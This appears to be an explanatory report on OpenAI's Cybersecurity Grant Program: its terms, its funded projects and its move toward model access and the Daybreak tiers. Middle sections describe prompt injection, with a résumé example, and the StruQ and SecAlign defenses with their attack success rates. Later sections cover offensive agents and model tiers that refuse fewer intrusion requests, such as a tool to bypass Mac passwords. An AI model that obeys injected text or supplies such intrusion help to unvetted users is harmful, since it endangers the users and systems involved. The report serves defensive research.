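# OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program: what it offered, what it funded and how it steers outside research

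## What did OpenAI offer in June 2023, and on what terms?

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program funds outside work on using AI to protect computer systems. It opened on June 1, 2023, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2023). OpenAI planned to give out $1 million in increments of $10,000, as cash, API credits or "equivalents", which it did not define. This was the company's second million-dollar grant program in under a month. The other sought democratic ways of making rules for AI systems, according to *OpenAI Will Award $1M for Generative AI Cybersecurity Programs* (2023). In *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, OpenAI later committed $10 million in credits through the cybersecurity program.

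API credits are a prepaid balance that a customer draws down by using OpenAI's models through its API (application programming interface), the channel through which the customer's software sends requests to a model. OpenAI charges for these requests by the token, a piece of a word; 1,000 tokens are about 750 words, according to OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023). Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026), the company's current general rules, credits have no cash value and expire after a year unless OpenAI specifies otherwise. A laboratory can use them to run OpenAI's models on its problem, but not to pay a student, buy a server or rent a competitor's model for comparison.

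### Defense, offense and the attacker's advantage

OpenAI offered support only for defensive security, which is work to prevent, find or respond to attacks on computer systems, or to repair the damage they cause. Offensive security is work that develops or carries out attacks, and much of it is legal. For example, a bank may hire a firm to break into the bank's network and report how it got in.

In the announcement, OpenAI repeated an old saying in the field, that defenders must succeed every time while "attackers only have to be right once". Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the usual reason, which is that defenders must secure everything an intruder could reach because a single gap is enough to get in. In a hypothetical case where a defender stops 99% of attempts and attempts are independent, the chance that at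 least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

But a similar calculation can favor the defender. The *First Key Update* to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment written for governments, points out that an intrusion usually takes several steps, each of which gives the defender an opportunity to notice it. An attacker with a 90% chance of passing each of seven steps unseen has only a 48% chance of passing all seven. Which calculation fits better depends on the system under attack and on how many failures the attacker can tolerate.

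Research has not settled whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer about what AI will do. A little experimental evidence comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack and protect machines set up for the purpose. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in such contests. It found no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of getting in when a defense had to keep the service running to count as a success. This is evidence against an inevitable attacker's advantage, though a contest with shared rules is very different from real conditions, such as those at a hospital that patches its machines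 slowly.

OpenAI argued that defenders' "coordination towards a common goal of keeping people safe" is more valuable than attackers' flexibility, but gave no evidence for this. Lohn makes the argument more carefully. Defenders far outnumber attackers, and a defender who discovers a new attack technique can share a way to recognize it, often automatically, which protects many others. Attackers who share tools risk teaching defenders about them. Sharing these detection methods does help defenders, but only once somebody has spotted the attack, and it helps less where repair is difficult, as with hardware flaws.

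Withers raises a problem more directly relevant to credits. The strongest AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computation each time someone uses them. Defenders may be unable to afford them across everything they protect, while attackers can spend heavily on one target. Free use of a model eases that shortage for whoever receives it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about model access and research funding, which is roughly the premise of OpenAI's fund.

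### What OpenAI wanted to fund

OpenAI set out three aims. The first was to "empower defenders", so that new AI capabilities would benefit them "first and most". The second was to develop ways to measure how good AI models are at security tasks. The third was to "elevate discourse", meaning more rigorous discussion of AI and security. OpenAI's staff also suggested sixteen projects, which fall roughly into four groups.

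| Kind of work | Suggested projects |
|---|---|
| Writing and repairing software | Find security flaws in source code; patch vulnerabilities automatically; prioritize and schedule updates; help developers make software secure by design and by default; help engineers build threat models; help developers port code to memory-safe languages |
| Detecting and investigating attacks | Detect and counter social engineering; automate incident triage; assist network or device forensics; create honeypots and other deceptions; help reverse engineers write malware signatures; produce threat intelligence for a particular organization |
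| Running an organization securely | Compare security controls with compliance rules; help end users adopt good practices |
| Groundwork for AI systems | Collect and label defenders' data to train defensive agents; develop confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models |

A honeypot is a decoy machine that no legitimate user has reason to touch, so anyone who logs in is suspect. A language model could fill it with believable files and keep the intruder busy. Incident triage means sorting security alerts by urgency, a job that overwhelms many teams. The suggestion about memory-safe languages addresses a common type of vulnerability. In older languages such as C, a faulty program can read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't, and attackers exploit this to take control. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but rewriting old code by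 hand is slow.

Automatic patching, the repair of flaws without a human programmer, has advanced the most in public tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one AI system in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted across 54 million lines of code, and patched 61%.

Nearly all of the suggestions on the list serve the aim of empowering defenders. None involves the program's other aims of measuring what models can do and encouraging public discussion. The list also doesn't mention prompt injection (hiding text in material a model reads so that the model follows an outsider's instructions), although OpenAI later funded work on it.

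### How OpenAI would choose

OpenAI accepted applications on a rolling basis, with no deadline. It promised "strong preference" to practical applications (tools, methods and processes). It wanted all projects to be intended for licensing or distribution "for maximal public benefit and sharing", and gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for that. It would not consider offensive-security projects "at this time".

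The exclusion of offensive work is hard to apply because offensive research can also serve defense. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), research on AI agents that break into systems is mainly meant to prepare defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and argues that defenders need offensive agents of their own, because existing defensive research looks for flaws in advance but struggles to predict how attacks will occur. OpenAI did not apply the exclusion strictly. The grantees in its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) include a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works on automating red-teaming, the authorized imitation of an attacker, which suggests that a project's purpose mattered more than its technique.

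There is still a decent case for the rule, because a fund that favors open release and also pays for attack tools would make those tools available to everyone.

### The terms of June 2023

Applicants accepted OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) by submitting a proposal. OpenAI kept sole discretion over acceptance and could change the terms at any time. Applicants had to be at least 18 and could not be nationals or residents of countries under US embargo. Grantees could spend an award only on the approved project and owed any tax on it. They could not transfer, exchange or sell credits, or redeem them for cash.

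Applicants kept ownership of all intellectual property in their proposals. They had to disclose earlier or ongoing research related to the submission, including any university program or third-party funding behind it. They could not include confidential, proprietary or sensitive material in the application because, OpenAI said, the program supported research meant for release.

The terms on publicity and liability favored OpenAI. It could use a participant's name, project title, website and a short description in its promotional materials, while participants could use OpenAI's name only to mention the award unless OpenAI approved other uses in writing. Participants agreed to cover OpenAI's losses from claims that a submission infringed someone's rights. OpenAI capped its own liability for direct damages at the size of the grant or $50, whichever was greater. It could also end the arrangement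 if it determined that someone's participation exposed it or anyone else to a risk of liability or harm.

OpenAI claimed no ownership of results and no right to review or block publication. It considered openness when selecting grantees, and openness appears in the terms as an intention, but no clause requires grantees to publish or release anything. By their own wording, the terms are the entire agreement between the two sides.

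### The application form

By July 2026, applicants had to complete a more demanding form, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*. They submit a one-sentence description, a plain-text proposal of up to 3,000 words, a problem statement of up to 200 words, relevant published papers and dated milestones. They also name the AI models they want to use, describe any new datasets and explain how they will share the results. They choose between a full research grant and credits alone, and say what they could do at different levels of funding. OpenAI advises them to keep projects small and warns that it has received thousands of applications and cannot answer everyone. It still excludes offensive projects "at this time", the same wording it used in 2023.

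Near the top of the application, OpenAI asks whether applicants have seen today's models "fall short in security applications", and if so to "show us the data that highlights those gaps". In a separate field, it invites them to share existing datasets. Records of where models fail help defenders know when not to trust a tool, which is a legitimate reason to ask for them. They are also useful to a company that trains models, so OpenAI can learn something even from an application it turns down.

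At the end of the form, the applicant acknowledges that OpenAI may already have, or may later develop, projects "similar to or identical to" the one submitted, and that nothing stops OpenAI from independently developing, funding or implementing them. Such a clause is ordinary for a company working on the same problems, since without it any rejected applicant could dispute a product that resembled the proposal. But applicants still have little protection. Copyright protects the wording of a proposal, not the idea in it, and OpenAI had already told applicants in the 2023 terms to send nothing confidential. Anyone with a commercially valuable idea would do well to protect it before applying.

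### What $10,000 buys

The $1 million would fund 100 awards at the smallest size, $10,000, or 20 at an average of $50,000. CoinGeek's *OpenAI launches $1M grant to support AI-backed cybersecurity initiatives* reported awards of "up to $10,000", but that figure was the increment, and OpenAI announced no maximum. OpenAI also did not say how much of the $1 million would be cash.

In cash, $10,000 pays for 200 hours of work at an assumed $50 an hour, or five weeks of one person's time before tax. The table shows what it buys in credits, using a simple job in which a model reads 6,000 tokens of source code and returns a 1,000-token list of suspected flaws. Launch prices for the company's leading model of 2023 come from OpenAI's *GPT-4*, and late 2026 prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The last row is a specialized security model that OpenAI lists under its trusted-access scheme.

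| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of one job | Jobs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | $0.24 | about 41,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | $8 / $40 | $0.088 | about 113,600 |
| gpt-6-cyber (2026) | $20 / $100 | $0.22 | about 45,500 |

This was plenty for the academic experiments of 2023. A study that ran 300 programs through GPT-4 ten times each would have cost $720. The 2026 figures overstate how much research the credits can fund, because researchers now use models as agents that make many calls on one task. If an agent made 500 calls of this size on each task, $10,000 would cover about 227 tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Credits are also cheaper to give than cash whenever the list price exceeds the cost of running the model.

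Press comment on the sum was brief. Naraine's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program*, in the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported it without judging it. Adams (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program As It Warns of "Risk Of Extinction"*, called the fund "arguably meager" for a company that projected $1 billion in revenue by 2024, and expected some people to see it as "a token gesture". The fund was 0.1% of that projection. By then, OpenAI was also offering up to $20,000, twice the smallest grant, to anyone who reported a security flaw in its products.

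## What did the program fund, and what came of it?

OpenAI funded under 3% of the applications it reviewed. It reported in June 2024 that it had received more than 600 applications. By March 2025 it had reviewed over a thousand and funded 28 projects, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). OpenAI has not published how much it paid them. If those projects had used up the whole $1 million, the average award would have been about $36,000, which pays for 18 weeks of one person's full-time work at the $50 an hour assumed earlier.

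In June 2024 OpenAI named eight grantees: five university groups, two companies and one individual. It picked them as highlights, so their projects are probably better than average. In its March 2025 update, OpenAI gave the total as 28 but named no new grantees.

### Securing AI systems

Three of the eight grantees worked on protecting AI systems themselves. The best documented is David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies defenses against prompt injection.

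An application that uses a language model usually joins the developer's instruction and outside text into a single string, and the model may follow instructions from anywhere in it. If an employer has a model score résumés from 1 to 10, an applicant can add a line in tiny type telling the model to print 10, and the model may well do it.

In *StruQ*, a paper from Wagner's laboratory, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace this to an old kind of flaw. Early telephone networks carried control signals and voices over the same channel, so a caller could get free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into the handset. The eventual fix was to carry them on separate channels, and *StruQ* attempts the same separation for language models.

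It has two parts. The first is a program that puts the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate sections. It marks the boundary with reserved symbols and deletes any copies of them from the data, so that an attacker can't fake a boundary. The second is training. The researchers took a standard collection of instructions with good answers and left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever an example included data, they added a second instruction to the data section, sometimes preceded by a fake answer to make the first task look finished. They trained the model to answer only the first instruction, which taught it to ignore instructions in the data section.

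The researchers tried more than a dozen kinds of attack on two small open models, Llama and Mistral, using 208 tasks. An attack succeeded if the model printed a word the attacker had asked for.

| Attack | Success on Llama, without / with StruQ | Success on Mistral, without / with StruQ |
|---|---|---|
| An extra instruction in the data | 6% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| A fake answer, then a new instruction | 96% / 0% | 96% / 0% |
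| Text that another language model wrote and refined | 97% / 9% | 100% / 36% |
| Text from an automated search that uses the model's internals | 97% / 58% | 99% / 56% |

StruQ stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks, with little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The automated search still succeeded more than half the time. That is a worst case, since the search needs about 256,000 queries per task and access to the model's internal calculations, but anyone who downloads an open model has that access. StruQ also works only in software where a developer can mark what counts as data, so it doesn't protect ordinary chatbots.

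A follow-up did much better against automated attacks. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training has a gap. It minimizes −log p(y₁ | x), where x is an input with an injection in it and y₁ is the response to the real instruction. This makes y₁ more likely. But a model can produce a vast number of different responses, so making one of them more likely does little to suppress y₂, the response to the injection. SecAlign trains on both responses and minimizes:

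−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

Here π is the probability the model gives a response, π₀ is that probability before this training began, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant, set to 0.1. The quantity shrinks as the right response becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. On two newer models, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time with no defense, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign.

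SecAlign is weaker when the injection comes at the start of the data, and its developers do not regard it as a complete solution. Other researchers soon attacked SecAlign and similar defenses in *May I have your Attention?* (2025), using methods tailored to the model's architecture.

Several months after the first version of StruQ, OpenAI researchers introduced a similar idea, the "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that a tool returns. Chen and colleagues write that it "can be viewed as a generalization of StruQ". OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini, released in 2024. This is the closest match between a grantee's research and an OpenAI product, but the similarity and timing don't establish that one led to the other, since several groups were working on separating instructions from data at the time.

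The other two grantees in this area worked on privacy. An attacker who can query a neural network may be able to reconstruct private data from its training set, and the usual defenses make the network less accurate or slower to train. OpenAI said that Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth College was developing defenses that avoid this trade-off, but reported no results.

The company Mithril Security worked on protecting the data users send to a model, which the administrators of the machine running the model could normally read. Mithril built a prototype that runs models inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the administrators cannot look into. The design relies on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Mithril released the code and a paper describing the architecture. The project is close to one of OpenAI's 2023 suggestions, confidential computing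 on GPUs. OpenAI called the result a proof of concept, which is fair because it shows that the design can work but not that it withstands a serious attacker.

### Using AI for defense

At Boston University, Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun were trying to make language models better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities in code. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how bad the models of 2023 were at this. It tested eight models on 228 pieces of code and graded their explanations as well as their verdicts.

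The test centered on 48 short programs, half with a vulnerability and half with the same vulnerability repaired. A model that labels every program vulnerable therefore scores 50%. Code Llama, an open model from Meta, scored exactly 50% with several wordings of the question. GPT-4 did best, but its score depended heavily on the wording. It got 27 of 48 right when the researchers just asked whether the code had a given flaw, and 43 with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

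The researchers then changed the code in ways that should not fool an expert, such as renaming functions or adding library calls. These changes led GPT-4 to give wrong answers in 17% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 26%. With the simplest prompt, naming an unsafe function "non_vulnerable" changed Code Llama's verdict from right to wrong in 9 of 12 cases. The models also did poorly on 15 real vulnerabilities from open-source projects, often flagging code that programmers had already repaired. Such false alarms matter a lot because someone has to check each one.

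This result is now out of date, because by 2025 some of the same researchers had agents doing a much harder task. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a team of agents entries from the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. For each entry, the agents had to rebuild the affected software, trigger the flaw and write a check to confirm they had done so. They succeeded with 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%), at an average cost of $2.77. The paper cites an earlier project in which human experts needed roughly ten hours for each vulnerability they reproduced.

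All 841 entries were newer than the training data of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the models used, so memorization can't explain the result. Much of the improvement over the 2023 test came from letting agents run code, see what failed and try again, which that test did not allow. On 15 vulnerabilities that the full system reproduced reliably, a single o3 agent with the same tools reproduced none, and the team of agents without its feedback loops reproduced only 5.

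Reproducing a vulnerability from a description is easier in one respect than finding an unknown one, since the agent knows what to look for. The DARPA competition mentioned earlier, in which AI systems searched for planted flaws, is closer to the original question. Given both results, the 2023 verdict is a poor guide to current models, and o3 is now well behind the most capable models. The study's method of pairing each flawed program with its repaired version is still a good way to catch a model that reports flaws where there are none.

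Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked on software that responds to an intruder without waiting for a human. Researchers usually build this software with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays through a simulated attack many times and learns which actions earn a good score. These programs are fast, but they struggle in unfamiliar networks and their actions are hard to explain. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the job instead.

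They used CAGE 4, a simulated network from an international research competition. Five defenders each guard part of the network while attackers try to spread through it and ordinary users try to work. A defender can inspect a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious software, restore a machine or block traffic. The defenders lose points whenever users cannot get a service, whether an attacker or a defender caused the outage.

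At every step, Castro and colleagues gave each language model a written summary of what it could see, and the model replied with an action and a reason. The defenders could also send each other eight bits per step. The researchers designed a code for reporting suspicious activity, the severity of any break-in and whether the sender was busy in these messages.

Across several attack strategies, a team of trained defenders averaged −493 points, far better than the −2,547 averaged by a team running on GPT-4o mini. The trained team took 45 seconds per experiment, not counting training, and the GPT-4o mini team took 78 minutes. Against an attacker focused on disrupting critical services, the language models did worse than no defense.

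The comparison favored the trained defenders, though. They had practiced on this scoring system, while the researchers deliberately told the language models nothing about it so that the models would act as they might on a real network. The score also counts only interruptions to service, so defenders lose no points when an intruder quietly takes over a machine. GPT-4o mini was also a compromise, because o3-mini scored best when the researchers put one language model on a team with four trained defenders, but it was the slowest model they tried. With only two games per setting, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the two full teams is too large to attribute to chance.

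The language models sometimes made basic mistakes, such as misreading which teammate had sent a warning. But they could defend a network without any training on it and give a reason for each action, although the reasons were sometimes wrong. A sensible design might leave routine reactions to a fast trained program and use a language model for slower decisions that somebody needs to review. The Santa Cruz group released its software, and *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), a project with US military funding, cites the group's study.

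CoGuard, the other company among the eight, uses AI to find software misconfigurations, such as a database that accepts connections from anyone on the internet. Existing tools compare settings with fixed rules, which go out of date as software changes. CoGuard's co-founder, Albert Heinle, was also using AI to keep the checks current. OpenAI did not report how many errors this work found or how many false alarms it raised.

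### Attack research and training

The project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ban on offensive work. Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly were automating red-teaming, or authorized attacks, with a language model that plans a step, carries it out, reports the result and plans again. They were also studying how well such agents perform in capture-the-flag contests. OpenAI did not explain the exception when it announced the grant.

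There are good reasons to allow some work of this kind. One of the program's aims was to measure what models can do in security, and measuring a model's ability to break into systems requires letting it try on practice targets. A strict ban on attack techniques would also rule out a lot of defensive research. Chen and colleagues had to adapt two automated attacks to prompt injection to find StruQ's weakness, and the Santa Cruz group needed simulated intruders.

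Those two projects, however, used attacks to test a defense. The MIT project was developing a tool that plans and carries out intrusions, and such a tool works equally well with or without the network owner's consent, whatever the grantee intended. If OpenAI wants to fund this work, it should care less about whether a project counts as "offensive" and more about who can get the finished tool.

Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, the only individual among the eight, taught people to use AI. He created a workshop on open-source intelligence (investigation using publicly available information) and a starter kit on AI security. He offered the training and free tools to students, journalists, investigators and security professionals, especially intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University and people who investigate atrocity crimes. OpenAI did not say how many people took part or what they did with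 the training.

### How much credit do the grants deserve?

Of the research discussed here, the Santa Cruz study has the clearest link to the program. Castro and colleagues thank OpenAI for API credits and funding through the "Cybergrant program", alongside two US government funders. As OpenAI said the project would, the study compares language models with trained defenders and examines how they work together. API credits suit this kind of research well because a full team of language models makes about 5,000 decisions in two games, and each decision takes a call to a model.

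The link is weaker at Berkeley. The StruQ researchers list OpenAI among nine backers, including Google and the US National Science Foundation, but do not mention the program. The SecAlign researchers, several of whom worked at Meta, do not list OpenAI.

The 2023 study by Ullah and colleagues does not credit the program either. It credits the National Science Foundation and a research partnership with the software company Red Hat. How the study relates to the program is unknown, but they published it only six months after the program opened, so it may have helped them win a grant rather than been paid for by one.

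Even an explicit acknowledgment doesn't show what would have happened without the money. An award of $36,000 would cover a small part of a project with several researchers, and groups with this many other funders would probably have done much of the work anyway. But the size of an award could understate its value. Credits can let a laboratory run an experiment it would otherwise skip, and contact with OpenAI's staff may matter more to some grantees than the money.

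OpenAI could estimate the program's effect using its list of more than a thousand applicants. It could compare what funded and narrowly rejected applicants had published or put into use two years later. With only 28 grants, the comparison would detect only a large effect, but it would still be much better evidence than a list of highlights.

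## How did the program change from research grants to model access?

By June 2024 OpenAI was giving defenders its products as well as research grants. OpenAI said it had given free accounts for ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of its chatbot, to "many in the cybersecurity community". It promised to keep doing so and to add ChatGPT Team and Enterprise, the versions for organizations, starting with the Research and Education Network for Uganda, which connects the country's universities and research institutes to the internet.

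OpenAI published no criteria for the free accounts and did not say how many it had given away. It described everyday uses, such as putting log entries (a computer's records of events) into plain language or quickly summarizing an incident. Its stated aim was to "enhance AI adoption in cyber defense". A short-staffed security team at a Ugandan university may well have benefited more from a free account than from a paper on prompt injection. But an account produces no findings others can use, and it introduces the team to a product OpenAI sells.

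### New research priorities in March 2025

OpenAI was still inviting research proposals in March 2025, when it asked for "a wider range of projects" and named five priorities. Only two of them closely resemble those it suggested in 2023.

| Priority in 2025 | Closest suggestions in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Detect and patch vulnerabilities with AI | Find security flaws in source code; patch vulnerabilities automatically |
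| Detect and respond to advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time) | Automate incident triage; assist network or device forensics |
| Stop models from exposing private training data | None |
| Make AI more accurate and reliable when it works with security tools | None |
| Protect AI agents against sophisticated attacks | None |

The priorities on training data and agents concern the security of AI systems themselves, which the 2023 list covered only through confidential computing. By 2024, before OpenAI listed these priorities, grantees at Dartmouth were already working on leaks of training data, and grantees at Berkeley on prompt injection, a common way to hijack an agent. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to care about agents when it published the new list, because it was introducing two, Operator and deep research. The new list dropped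 honeypots, compliance checks and memory-safe languages, although it didn't bar proposals about them.

OpenAI also introduced microgrants, paid in API credits, for researchers who wanted to try out an idea quickly. It did not say how large they were. Credits can't pay for the months of analysis that a promising result requires, so the value of a microgrant depends a lot on whether a full grant might follow.

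### Credits for teams with a record of repairs

The bigger change came on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through the program, ten times the original fund. At the late 2026 prices given earlier, that buys about 91,000 agent tasks of 500 calls each on OpenAI's specialized security model. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI invited applications from teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In 2023 it had mainly asked for a practical idea and a plan to share the results. The new requirement favors established security firms, and a doctoral student with a clever defense but no record of fixing vulnerabilities would struggle to meet it.

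Grantable's directory entry, *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, reproduces an update of the same date saying the program would "focus on large-scale deployment of our models". OpenAI's announcement does not contain that sentence, so the directory is the source for the wording. The announcement describes much the same purpose for the credits, which is to accelerate "the use of our frontier models for defensive cybersecurity work".

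### Why permission became worth as much as money

OpenAI announced the credits together with Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models for security work. The scheme addresses the problem that a request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether the sender wants to fix them or exploit them. This problem grows as models improve. Misjudging the sender did little harm when a model could only complete a few lines of code, but by February 2026 OpenAI had models that could work on a complex task for hours or days.

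OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and ran automated monitors to catch suspicious activity. It acknowledged that these measures could also hinder legitimate security work. Trusted Access relies on knowing who the user is, so OpenAI has to infer less from the request. Researchers who needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program. Approved users still could not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization.

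In May 2026 OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines models, tools and approved access for cyber defense. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents it as a more open rival to Mythos, an Anthropic model with tightly restricted access. In August OpenAI added two levels of access, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often its models completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or turning a limited account into full control of a machine.

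| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A laboratory with a million dollars in credits but only standard access can spend almost none of them on this kind of work. Blue hardly helps because it removes only the filters around the model, which still refuses many requests on its own. OpenAI trained the models in Red to refuse less.

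The table exaggerates the problem for ordinary defenders because OpenAI designed the test around advanced requests. Blue covers code review, malware analysis and checking that a patch works, which is most of what a typical security team needs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), it does not cover working out whether a newly found flaw is exploitable, which a researcher often needs to know to judge how urgent a repair is.

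Approved teams seem to gain more from Red's permissions, which OpenAI withholds from everyone else, than from any added skill in the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Sol also did better on a harder attack test under its standard limits.

There are good reasons to withhold it. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protections and decrypts the browser's cookies, which could let a thief into the owner's accounts. Of the four setups in the table, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. OpenAI checks the identity of approved users, monitors them and makes them attest to lawful use. But this means one company decides both who gets free credits and who gets useful answers for them. That power may not last, since OpenAI predicted in February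 that other providers would soon offer many models with strong security skills, including some anyone can download.

### The recipients of April 2026

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named four security companies as initial recipients of the $10 million: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits.

Socket looks for malicious code in packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. Gooding (2026) explains in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* that the company runs OpenAI's models on new packages almost as soon as they appear. Speed matters because other software may download a bad package within minutes. Socket identified the malicious package used in an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript component, six minutes after it was published.

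Semgrep sells a tool that checks customers' code using AI models and fixed rules. The models help find flaws, sort them by urgency and suggest repairs. Semgrep (2026) reports that users agree with 95% of the tool's sorting decisions, across more than six million findings. That is encouraging, but agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check because a busy user may accept a wrong answer.

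Calif and Trail of Bits pair the models with expert vulnerability researchers. For example, Calif's researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find flaws in the FreeBSD operating system that let an ordinary user gain greater control. They then built working attacks to confirm the flaws.

Five of the eight grantees that OpenAI highlighted in 2024 were university groups that mainly produced methods and papers. The 2026 recipients apply models to large amounts of real software, so their work can protect people much sooner. It is less clear whether they needed the help. Gooding writes that Socket had been investing in this approach "since before these programs existed", and the company's website advertises a $1 billion valuation. OpenAI also wrote that defenders in Trusted Access would help it "learn from real-world use" and improve its safety systems.

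Gooding called the grant program "a new initiative" when it was almost three years old, but the description fits the offer, which had changed in size, form of payment and intended recipient. Whether OpenAI still awards research grants is unclear. In July 2026 the application form still let applicants choose between a full research grant and credits alone, but the only grantees OpenAI has named since June 2024 are these four companies.

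### Patch the Planet

Under Daybreak, OpenAI has started two more efforts to support defenders, both separate from the grant program. The first, Patch the Planet, began in June 2026 and sends security engineers to help open-source maintainers, who often look after their projects in their spare time. Early participants included the Python programming language and cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

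OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers first ask maintainers what help their project needs. The engineers then use OpenAI's models to search for flaws, confirm the serious ones, write and test patches, and report them through the project's usual channels. Maintainers decide which patches to accept. They also receive ChatGPT Pro, API credits and, under some conditions, Codex Security, a code-checking tool.

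Trail of Bits supplied most of the engineers for the first round. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted. The engineers also filed 51 public reports, 19 of which maintainers had closed with a fix. These counts include ordinary improvements, such as additional tests, but not flaws that the engineers reported privately.

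By late October, a running tally from Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Projects had adopted fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. Trail of Bits classed the remaining two-thirds as "reported + confirmed", apparently the stage before a fix. Some of these bugs will never need a fix, because the total includes reports that were closed after someone inspected them. Many published entries concern a single project, Scapy, a tool for creating and inspecting network traffic. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much safer widely used software has become.

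Human review separates this work from the many AI-generated reports that maintainers complain about. Engineers at Trail of Bits checked every security finding before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates, compared the finding with the project's documentation and corrected its severity. The models still raised many false alarms and, without guidance, rated everything critical. HackerOne, which helps validate the findings, writes in *Patch the Planet* that automated tools have made it easier to file a report than to confirm one.

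Good reports can get a quick response. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and adopted fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours. Another maintainer, quoted by Trail of Bits, said the team had found nine new vulnerabilities in four days and that its reports were better than all the others the project had received that year. Trail of Bits chose which praise to publish on its website, but maintainers are good judges of bug reports.

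Searching for software flaws now takes much less work. GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to set up a laboratory for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Trail of Bits estimated that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks, though OpenAI reports the estimate as "at least several weeks". Trail of Bits concludes that most of the effort in security work now comes after a flaw is found, in confirming it, writing an acceptable patch and coordinating its disclosure.

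If that is right, API credits pay mainly for the part of the job that is getting cheaper. A grantee with plenty of engineers can still use them well, but a project with one overworked maintainer probably can't. Patch the Planet helps such projects because it also provides people.

### A billion dollars of access

The second effort under Daybreak is much larger. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on September 3, commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months. It prioritizes organizations with few security resources, including water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The offer starts in the United States, with other countries to follow. OpenAI wants these defenders to find and fix weaknesses before AI-assisted attacks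 become more common.

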